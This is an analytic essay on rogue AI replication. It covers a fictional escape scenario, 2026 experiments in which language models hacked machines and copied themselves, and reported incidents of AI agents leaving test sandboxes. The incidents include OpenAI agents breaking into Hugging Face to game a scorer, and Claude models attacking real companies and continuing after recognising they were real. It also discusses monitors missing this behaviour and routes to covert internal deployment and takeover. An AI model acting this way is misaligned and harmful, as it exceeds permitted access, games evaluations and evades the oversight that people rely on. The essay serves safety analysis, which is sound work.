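Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* explores a world in which escaped AIs lag behind the laboratories for a long time. It borrows its fictional companies and models from AI 2027. To prepare for it, Ånestrand compared other stories of escaped AIs in *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, without trying to decide which was most plausible.

In the scenario, somebody releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026, some months after the first AI capable of rogue replication appears. People deliberately set many copies loose, and by November about 100,000 are running. About 70% of them are trying to make money, often for the people who launched them, 20% are engaged in cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals, and 3% want to cause destruction. Governments target the most harmful ones first, because eliminating every rogue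 AI would require shutting down most data centres. These dates have already passed, so the order of events is more useful than the timing.

At first the rogue AIs can improve only by retraining their weights slightly and by getting better programs to run around the model. They gain much more from Agent-2, a leading model from an American laboratory. China steals it, and both China and the United States deploy it for cyberwarfare. Within a month it is available to anyone with enough computing power, and it replaces most of the existing rogue AIs as their number grows to about a million. This is a crude version of the fourth step, since the population becomes more capable by absorbing other people's work, but most of the AIs in it are replaced rather than improved.

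In October 2027 Agent-4 learns that its developer is about to replace it with a safer AI. It escapes, copies itself rapidly and begins to develop a successor, Agent-5. The United States and China respond by building an aligned superintelligence together and introducing hardware that rogue AIs cannot use. Their side has more resources than Agent-5, but a war could destroy both, so they negotiate and Agent-5 receives territory in space. Meanwhile, an engineered pandemic breaks out, possibly because terrorists used a leaked model, so people suffer a catastrophe even though they keep a share of the future.

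All five steps happen in this scenario, and Ånestrand disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares only about what happens after the fifth. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that the only realistic time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before it exists. Ånestrand's settlement requires people to build an aligned superintelligence within months of Agent-4's escape, while Agent-5 still has something to fear from them. If alignment took several more years, Agent-5 might have no reason to negotiate.

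## 2026: experiments in which AI copied itself between machines

In Ånestrand's scenario, about 100,000 rogue AIs are running by November 2026. In actual experiments that year, three groups of researchers tested how much of the copying this would require could be done by AI models, using machines the researchers controlled. Earlier tests had either given the model login details for a second machine or scored each skill separately. Palisade Research tested whether a model could break into another machine and copy itself there in one run. A team led from Toronto tested whether the copies could run on the computers they took over, and Anthropic tested whether cheap household devices would be enough.

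### Breaking in and copying in one run

Palisade described its tests in May 2026, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In each run, an AI agent on one machine had to break into a second machine, copy a model there along with the program that turns the model into an agent, and start the copy. Palisade counted a run as a success if the copy answered a request. The second machine hosted a website that the researchers had built with no defenses and a single weakness that was fairly easy to exploit. They gave the agent one instruction to break in and copy, and nobody helped it after that.

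The table gives the results for the first machine the agents attacked. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, and the last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | What it tried to install | Success when it did not refuse | Success counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
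| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 0% | 0% |

The best-known figure, 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, is the rate at which it copied a different model rather than itself. Claude and GPT run on their companies' servers, and the agents that used them had no access to their weights, so they installed a Qwen model that Palisade had left on the starting machine. Any further attack by that copy would have relied on Qwen's skill, and Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts.

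The success rates are also imprecise, because those for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are each based on 36 attempts in which the model didn't refuse. Opus 4.6's true rate could be between about 65% and 90%, and GPT-5.4's between about 20% and 50%. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. Refusals are a weak safeguard in an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing.

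Most of the progress within the Claude family was in installing the copy. Opus 4.5 took full control of the second machine in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse, but it left a working copy in only six. Opus 4.6, released three months later, was no better at breaking in, but it nearly always got the model running, an improvement that hacking scores alone would not have shown.

Palisade also tested whether the copies could copy themselves. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of their attempts on a second target, and the next generation succeeded in 6% of its attempts on a third. Each target had a different weakness, so the decline may not mean the copies were getting worse. In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. Palisade then stopped the run while the last copy was still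 working. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, crossing borders was no harder for the agent than moving between machines in the same region. However, the researchers had arranged for each copy to find its next target at a known address, and one successful chain is not enough to estimate a success rate.

A population of copies grows only if each copy produces more than one other, on average, before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 9%, a copy would need about eleven suitable targets to produce one new copy. Outside a laboratory, a suitable target would have to be reachable over the internet, poorly defended and powerful enough to run the model. Palisade considers finding such machines the likely main obstacle, but did not test whether a model could do it. A copy with money could instead rent a machine able to run Qwen3.6-27B for a dollar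 or two an hour.

### A worm that devises its own attacks

A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help. WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, relied on one weakness, and a patch for it had been available for months. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a worm driven by a language model could work out a different attack for each machine, so that no single patch would stop it.

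The team, mostly from the universities of Toronto and Cambridge, used an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU. They released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and smaller internet-connected devices, and gave each machine a type of weakness common in company networks. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time. On average, the worm took control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them, or 62% of the network. (The paper gives the share of machines it controlled as 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%.) The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

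Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37%. The worm reached more than 37% of the network because it could try again after failing. If every attempt had an independent 37% chance, about 60% of machines would be infected within two attempts and 75% within three. In practice, some machines were much harder to infect than others. On average, 13 of the 33 had no copy of the worm after a week, although the researchers had put a weakness in every machine.

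This worm did not need to earn money. When it took over a machine with a GPU, it ran the model there, and copies on weaker devices sent their queries to that machine. Replication researchers had usually assumed that an escaped AI would need an income, which is the third step of the five-step scenario. An AI that runs on stolen computers could skip most of this step, because the owners would pay for the hardware and electricity. But it would depend on the owners not noticing, and somebody probably looks after a machine with a GPU because it is expensive.

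The worm also gave a small example of the fourth step, using other people's discoveries. Three of the weaknesses became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended, but the worm exploited them by reading the security notices. Guan and colleagues say that it can use a new notice within hours, whereas organisations often take much longer to repair their machines. A security notice describes one fault in one product, though, and reading it did not change the model's weights. Turning a paper about a new training method into a better model would take much more work.

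The researchers had done some of the hard thinking in advance. Small models forget what they have already tried and lack technical knowledge, so the researchers wrote an elaborate program around the model that records its progress and supplies facts when it needs them. The worm carried this program from machine to machine. The researchers believe the program explains why their model did so much better than small models had in earlier tests.

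The test network was also easier to cross than most real ones because any machine could reach any other, which the researchers describe as the worst case. Even a basic division of the network into separate parts would have greatly reduced the spread. The worm took about five days to reach half the machines. It spread more slowly than ordinary worms because it needed hundreds of answers from the model for each target. The researchers chose not to make it hide.

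Guan and colleagues kept the name of the model and important parts of the program secret. This makes misuse harder, but outsiders cannot tell how much the result depends on those parts. The researchers defend publishing by saying that criminals and governments are probably doing similar work and that staying silent would have been unethical. David Lie, a Toronto professor who knew of the research but did not take part, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* and wanted countermeasures as soon as possible. Clark suggests that people may have to release defensive AI agents onto the internet, like white blood cells. This resembles the guard AI that somebody proposed in 2010 and carries the same risk that the guard's own goals are slightly wrong.

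### Models on cheap devices

Both these studies needed machines with powerful processors, which are fairly rare and which companies tend to watch. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to spread across internet-connected household devices.

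They first tested whether a useful model could run on such devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that they used 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory each. The model was a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights. No single box could hold it, so each ran a small piece. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, the researchers divided up the model themselves and the boxes shared a local network. The experiment therefore shows that a copy could run on such hardware, but does not show whether an AI could install one there.

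The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, an answer of 500 tokens, somewhat less than a page of text, would take 21 minutes. If breaking into a machine took 300 such answers, in line with the hundreds that the Toronto worm needed, the TV boxes would spend about four and a half days on each machine. Zhou and Freeman also expect a population of this kind to take days to double.

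A second experiment tested whether AI models could get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware, which often means working through a long series of error messages. A model with 9 billion weights succeeded on eight of the nine types of hardware. Small models also did better when they left notes for later copies, with the success rate of set-up attempts rising from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones.

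To test the whole process, the researchers made eight cloud machines imitate Android devices, cut them off from the outside world and started a worm on one of them. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, directed the worm. The worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed every step. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

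Here, too, one model did the work and a different one spread. GLM-5.2 was too big for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a model with 8 billion weights on each device. If a population of AIs had only such devices to run on, switching off that server would leave it without its most capable model.

Zhou and Freeman's warning depends on small models closing this gap. They make what they call a rough estimate that if small models keep improving at their past rate, one will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, and that small models able to spread by copying their own weights may be possible soon afterwards. A small model that equalled GLM-5.2 in this test would still have to do as well while running at TV-box speed, on real devices with at least some protection.

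A home experiment published ten days later illustrates how hard it may be to find a model of the right size. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tried a Google model with 1 billion weights on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, as much as one of the TV boxes. The model's file was under a gigabyte, so a single device could run it. Saxton's instructions set out three rules and named the only three devices that the model could operate. The model followed the rules at first, but later reported switching on a garage light, which was not among the three devices and does not exist. One evening's trial proves little, but a model that small would have great difficulty with a task as long as replication, and a larger model that might manage it needs many devices for each copy.

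### Objections to the experiments

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic had designed its experiment to succeed and still had not demonstrated the headline claim. As Nolan reports, he pointed out that the researchers' own software started the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines did not require a login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from The Register, a technology news site. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the study as a reminder to watch for when models become capable enough.

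Zhou and Freeman had already conceded in their paper that their result was an upper bound, because the machines were unprotected, and that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer is right that the experiment did not show an AI spreading by itself through household devices, but it does show that installing a model on unfamiliar machines, which would be the hardest part for a conventional worm, is no longer much of an obstacle for a good open-weight model.

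The objection about unprotected machines applies less to the Palisade and Toronto experiments, in which the agents had to break in. But the researchers had planted the weaknesses, and Euronews notes of Palisade's tests that real networks often have stronger protection. Palisade replies that AI is getting better at breaking in anyway, and that its own contribution concerns what happens afterwards. That is reasonable, but an AI's chance of spreading in the real world depends on both steps, so even one that copies itself reliably is unlikely to spread far if it rarely breaks in.

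All three groups told the AI to spread, so they measured its ability and learned almost nothing about whether an AI would try to spread without being told to. Palisade mentions an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model took opportunities to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. An AI can therefore try to escape without a direct instruction, but the researchers had given this one a very specific reason to.

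The model's lack of a motive would not matter if a person supplied one. In Palisade's four-country run, each copy passed the original instruction to the next, so a human had to give it only once. A criminal could start such a chain with a model that had no goals of its own. The result would be a dangerous worm but not an unaligned AGI, and it would have no plan beyond the one in the instruction.

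Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company network would probably attract attention, and one of them thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate because it needs so much hardware. Qwen3.5-122B, the model that Claude and GPT installed in Palisade's tests, takes up about 119 gigabytes. Palisade agrees that defenders could notice such transfers, or the sudden heavy use of processors, but says that companies working with AI move large models all the time. It also says that making a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while the typical company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion. The 10-day figure covers every kind of intrusion, though, and a thief who reads a few documents is much harder to notice than a model that fills a disk and occupies two expensive processors.

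Smaller, less capable models are easier to move, so this objection is strongest against the AI in the five-step scenario, which would be at least as capable as a skilled person and might be far larger than any model in these tests. Landymore quotes Ladish's prediction that a rogue AI will be able to get its own weights out and copy itself to thousands of computers. Palisade's experiments support the part about copying, but only for open-weight models and easy targets. They did not test whether a leading model could get its weights out of a company's data centre, where such an AI would have to start.

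### From eight devices to a million

Growth by doubling looks slow at first and then becomes very fast. Suppose that a worm like the one in Anthropic's warning starts on 8 devices, and that the number doubles every three days. After *n* doublings there are

*8 × 2ⁿ*

devices. Seventeen doublings make 1,048,576, so the worm passes a million in 51 days. At that point it would be adding devices at the rate of another million every three days.

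If each copy needs 15 devices, as the 26-billion-weight model did, a million devices can run about 67,000 copies. Such a worm would have to start with at least 15 devices, because eight could not run one copy. Each copy would take 21 minutes to write most of a page and would be much less capable than the best AI of 2026.

According to 量子位, Anthropic calculated that 2 million hijacked devices would run about 133,000 copies, with the combined power of about 40 H100s, a type of GPU common in data centres. Criminals had captured about that many TV boxes and similar devices in a real network. Half as many devices would equal about 20 H100s. At the prices Palisade gives, anyone could rent that much computing power for $50 to $80 an hour. By comparison, Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's story runs for one night on 200,000 GPUs.

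So an AI with money would have little reason to take over a million TV boxes for their computing power. It might want them because nobody could go to a million homes to switch them off, while a cloud company can close an account in minutes.

It would probably not keep doubling every three days, either. The supply of vulnerable devices is limited, and as the worm takes more of them it spends more of its time on devices that it already has. A standard equation for this kind of growth is

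*dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)*

where *N* is the number of captured devices, *K* is the number that the worm could ever capture, and *r* is the rate of growth at the start. When *N* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. If *K* is 2 million, the worm takes about 54 days to reach a million, only slightly longer than before. By then it is growing at half its original rate, and it never passes 2 million. A limited supply of devices therefore does little to delay the first million, but it puts a ceiling on the final number.

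Cleaning up captured devices can slow the earlier stages. If owners or internet companies clean up a tenth of them every three days, the number grows by a factor of 1.8 in that time instead of 2, and reaches a million in about 60 days. To stop the growth, they would have to clean up half of the devices every three days. That would be difficult with cheap TV boxes, which may never receive security updates and whose owners may not know that anything is wrong. It would be much easier to close the weakness before the worm arrived, or to react while it was still on a few thousand devices.

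The 15 devices in a copy would also have to keep working together. If each is switched on 95% of the time and the copy has no spares, all 15 are on together only 46% of the time. Spares would solve this but reduce the number of copies. Devices in different homes would exchange data more slowly than boxes on one local network, so a copy might generate fewer than 0.39 tokens a second.

None of this growth is self-improvement, because every copy on day 51 has the same weights as the first and would score about the same on a test of ability.

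The notes in Anthropic's experiment come closest to an exception. Later copies were better at setting up a model because earlier ones had written down what worked. But the notes concerned one task, on which no copy can score above 100%. For each improvement to lead to another, copies with better notes would have to become better at AI research, then use that research to make better copies. Training new weights would be extremely slow with computing power equivalent to 20 GPUs spread across a million homes. The worm could far more easily replace its model with a newer open-weight one, as happens to most of the rogue AIs in Ånestrand's scenario. Its abilities would then rise each time somebody else published a better model that its devices could run.

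## 2026: AI agents that left their test environments

During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly broke into real computers that their developers had not meant them to access. These accidents provide some evidence of what a model will do when nobody has told it to spread.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by autonomous AI agents that carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company did not know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

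OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline and isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a note for others on an internal server on 12 May, and another agent reached the internet on 26 May. By early July the agents were using the server so heavily that it crashed. Rebuilding it erased their messages, but the agents soon had a new message board and were online again. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI had opened a security investigation after the crash but uncovered the attack only after an alert on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first agent got online.

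One internal team at OpenAI saw some of the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with the crash in July did not realise how much these mattered. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff didn't notice for weeks, which is true of the company's response but not of every employee.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

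The agents took control of some of Hugging Face's internal systems and obtained credentials and a small amount of private data, but the company found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and by 19 July had administrator access to a research cluster.

Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack. Safeguards on the leading commercial models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that also directed the worm in Anthropic's experiment. An attacker's model may have no such safeguards, which puts defenders at a disadvantage unless they have a capable model of their own ready.

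### What the agents were after

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task asks a model to break into a program through a specific weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board.

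OpenAI says the agents' main motive was to cheat by finding answers online. But METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task. They had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the string. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier.

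METR classified the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were looking for information about the scorer or access to it, 89 for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 for credentials or infrastructure that the group could share. Survival, money and freedom from OpenAI do not appear among the motives.

These figures are rough. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also limited the investigation to a period ending on 13 July, before the attacking agents got into its research cluster.

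The agents helped one another a surprising amount. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn more about the scorer, often under pressure from agents organising the work. One agent left its notes to a newer agent with the same task, and the newer agent went on to direct hundreds of others. In his 2022 argument, Karnofsky simply assumed that AIs would cooperate. These agents, mostly copies of one model with a few of another, cooperated readily even though they had different tasks and nobody had told them to.

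However, the agents did not behave as a single mind. They overwrote one another's work, and after one accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. A few refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of 533 agents already using the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many recognised in their reasoning that they had no permission. One held back until another agent posted the word "GO", then carried on as if that gave it permission.

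OpenAI suspects that its training was partly responsible. It had trained models to work in teams on some tasks, and they seem to have carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. During one training run that contributed to the research model, attempts at complex cheating became more common, and training then reinforced them. The reward only approximated what OpenAI wanted, which is an ordinary way for an AI to become unaligned.

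### Anthropic's review

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs. Each time, Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open.

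In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An unreleased research model broke into one company's systems but stopped once it concluded that they were real. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

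Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this figure doesn't measure how often Claude would attack a real system given the chance, because many of the runs may never have had an open connection. In a later simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had apparently assumed that everything it encountered was part of the exercise. Its later assessment was harsher. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run and gave it stronger hints that the internet was real. It mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The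 research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it usually kept attacking when they reran it.

The assessment also reports a fourth case, from January 2026, in which a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after finding no way to abort its task. A much wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. In all four cases, a single copy of Claude worked alone on the task it had been given.

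Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account. To pay for one, it searched for cryptocurrency and tried to use other people's payment credentials. When this failed, it found a free alternative.

### Further cases in August and September

Outside testers found more incidents that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute could not yet say when the agent had understood that its actions were real. OpenAI reported two incidents in which its models exceeded the limits outside testers had intended.

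In September, Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum and that the company did not disclose this for weeks. Later that month, OpenAI paused training for the second time since July because agents had again escaped from an isolated test environment. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

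*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. That is far less than eight weeks, but Palisade's agents needed only 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A leading model would probably take longer to copy than the smaller ones in Palisade's tests, so a 30-minute response might be fast enough.

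There may be many more such episodes. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of them. Most are probably minor, since Anthropic found so few serious ones in its wider search, but neither company has published a full count.

### Copying, resources and lasting goals

The table compares the cases with what the second and third steps of the scenario require. The public accounts of the August and September cases are brief, so "none reported" is weak evidence that there were none.

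| Case | Copied its own weights | Sought lasting resources | Had a goal beyond the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, May to July | None reported | Credentials and a captured machine, for use during the test | Only to help other agents cheat on theirs |
| Claude Mythos 5, malicious package | No | Money for one phone number, without success | None found |
| Claude in the other three incidents | None reported | None reported | None found |
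| Cases reported in August and September | None reported | None reported | None reported |

So no model in these public cases took the second step, copying itself to outside computers, without being told to. The agents at OpenAI had little reason to copy themselves. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them for the tests, and whenever a new batch started, some of the new agents found the message board and joined in. The group grew without any agent copying its weights, and its projects continued after individual agents stopped because the notes stayed on the board. An AI outside the company would have to make its own copies.

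The evidence is mixed on the third step, obtaining money and computing power. The agents at OpenAI took over a virtual computer that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting, and used it as a base. But OpenAI still paid for the computing that the models ran on. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, at least one mistook this for a fault and decided to wait for the service to recover. Rogue replication, as METR defines it, would require an AI to keep its resources while people tried to take them away.

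These cases show that an AI with no long-term ambition can start looking for money, credentials and machines if it has a task it cannot finish and a strong tendency to keep trying. If developers give similar models work that lasts for months, the same tendency could give the models a reason to keep resources for that long, and being shut down would be another obstacle to finishing.

Better safeguards might prevent much of this. Both companies had switched off some of their usual protections for the tests. OpenAI found that attempts to compromise its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for the public ChatGPT. It also found that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But one of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the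 Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated.

### Rogue deployments inside a company

An unaligned AI might not need to leave its developer's computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines what it calls a rogue deployment, "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and described how they monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It also concluded that the agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust against efforts to find and remove them, but it expected this to change substantially within months.

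The companies could withdraw from the exercise without a public announcement, and they could remove non-public information about themselves. METR says it also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor important to its conclusions. If these terms biased the report, they probably made it too favorable to the companies.

A rogue deployment inside the AI's developer would avoid most of the work in steps two and three. The developer already stores the weights and pays for the hardware and electricity. The AI might also be able to read the developer's unpublished research. But the developer can switch off every machine the AI runs on, so the AI's survival depends on nobody finding it.

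The July agents were not quite a deployment of this kind, because OpenAI had started all the runs itself. They were also fragile. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at once, including all those METR had identified as main organisers of the attack, and activity fell sharply. METR does not know why they stopped.

Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used in 2022, was one of the investigators. Cotra (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents will probably be able to establish a lasting, hidden deployment within six months, by early 2027. The deployment could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models as the company built them. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the agents might gradually gain control of the company's AI development, and eventually of governments and armies that relied on its systems.

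Cotra thinks the July incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating researchers knew of half a year earlier. This is an impression rather than a calculation, and the remaining steps may be harder than the ones so far. A commenter on the essay suggests more simply that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, which describes the July agents well. But agents that hid from a scorer to complete a task could also hide from people for the same reason, and Cotra points out that the July agents were hardly trying to hide from people.

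More capable models may be harder to control. Anthropic reports that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance, and that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. It wants AI companies to coordinate the pace of development in a way others can verify, partly so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of its newer Astra-class models whenever they use tools, because they may have critical hacking capabilities. In late August 2026, OpenAI still had its largest planned training run on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment.

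A company afraid to release a model might keep it for internal use only, which would keep it away from criminals and careless customers. But if the company used the model mainly for its own research, it would give the model the access that a rogue deployment needs.

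## 2026: whether copies outside the laboratories could keep up

An AI that escapes its developer's data centre loses access to the developer's resources, while the developer goes on building better models. An escaped AI that falls far behind may still do harm or be hard to remove, but it is unlikely to decide who controls the future. Whether it can keep up depends on how much computing power it gets, how much it learns from other people's work and how much it discovers by itself.

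### Computing power

An escaped AI would be weakest in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that the AI computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate the quarterly addition doubles about every nine months, so an AI that only kept the machines it had would soon hold a much smaller share of the total.

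Suppose that a laboratory's computing power also grows 2.5-fold a year, and that an escaped AI starts with one ten-thousandth as much. If the AI expands by 10% a month, it grows slightly more than threefold a year and catches up after roughly 40 years. If it doubles every month, it catches up in 15 months. By then, though, it would be using as many processors as a leading AI company, and it would have to rent, buy or steal them. Bogaart and colleagues also report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The US and Chinese governments could therefore order the owners of most of this computing power to check who their customers are.

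Scattered home devices are also badly suited to training a better model. Processors that train a large model together have to exchange results constantly, which requires very fast connections that home devices lack. Rented machines in a single data centre have these connections, but the AI can use them only as long as it can keep renting them.

It is less clear how much computing power AI research needs. If most progress came from clever ideas that small experiments could test, an escaped AI might do useful research with little computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers this question for laboratories whose computing power stays fixed. He thinks recent evidence rules out the strongest version of the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold AI research back. But the shortage could still start to matter later, and some new methods may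 work only in very large training runs. An escaped AI would meet both problems long before a laboratory did. It could read about a method that needs a very large training run and still be unable to use it.

### Other people's ideas

The escaped AI would do better at using other people's work. Open-weight models would be especially useful to it, because anyone who downloads one gets the results of a company's research without repeating the training.

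How far open-weight models trail the frontier depends on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days they took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. In cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This measure is probably more relevant to an AI that has to break into computers and defend its own. Both measures probably understate the gap to the laboratories' best systems, because the companies also have stronger models they have not released.

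The lag also limits how far an escaped AI can fall behind. Suppose an AI escapes with the best weights in the world and cannot improve them. If open-weight models stay three months behind the best models, somebody will publish an equally good model about three months later, and better ones after that. The AI could switch to the newer model, as most of the rogue AIs do in Ånestrand's scenario, or train itself on that model's answers. Switching would keep it three months behind the best models for as long as companies kept publishing, provided it could pass its goals on to each new model.

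To do better than this, an AI would need the laboratories' methods, and the laboratories increasingly keep the important ones secret. Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research, then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The cuts would also keep that information from an escaped AI, unless it broke into the company's systems.

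Companies sometimes publish results without the methods. In November, OpenAI released figures showing how well its models since GPT-3.5 predict text, and Anthropic did the same in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that laboratories rarely share such data and wants to use the data to help them slow down together if safety requires it. Competitors can use these figures to see how far behind they are, but they would still need the methods to catch up.

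In Kokotajlo's model of public and private discoveries, an escaped AI that cannot steal secrets is the weakest competitor because it has only the public discoveries. It might move ahead for a time if it obtained several laboratories' secrets at once, but Anthropic's cuts show that at least one company is reluctant to disclose its own.

### Research of its own

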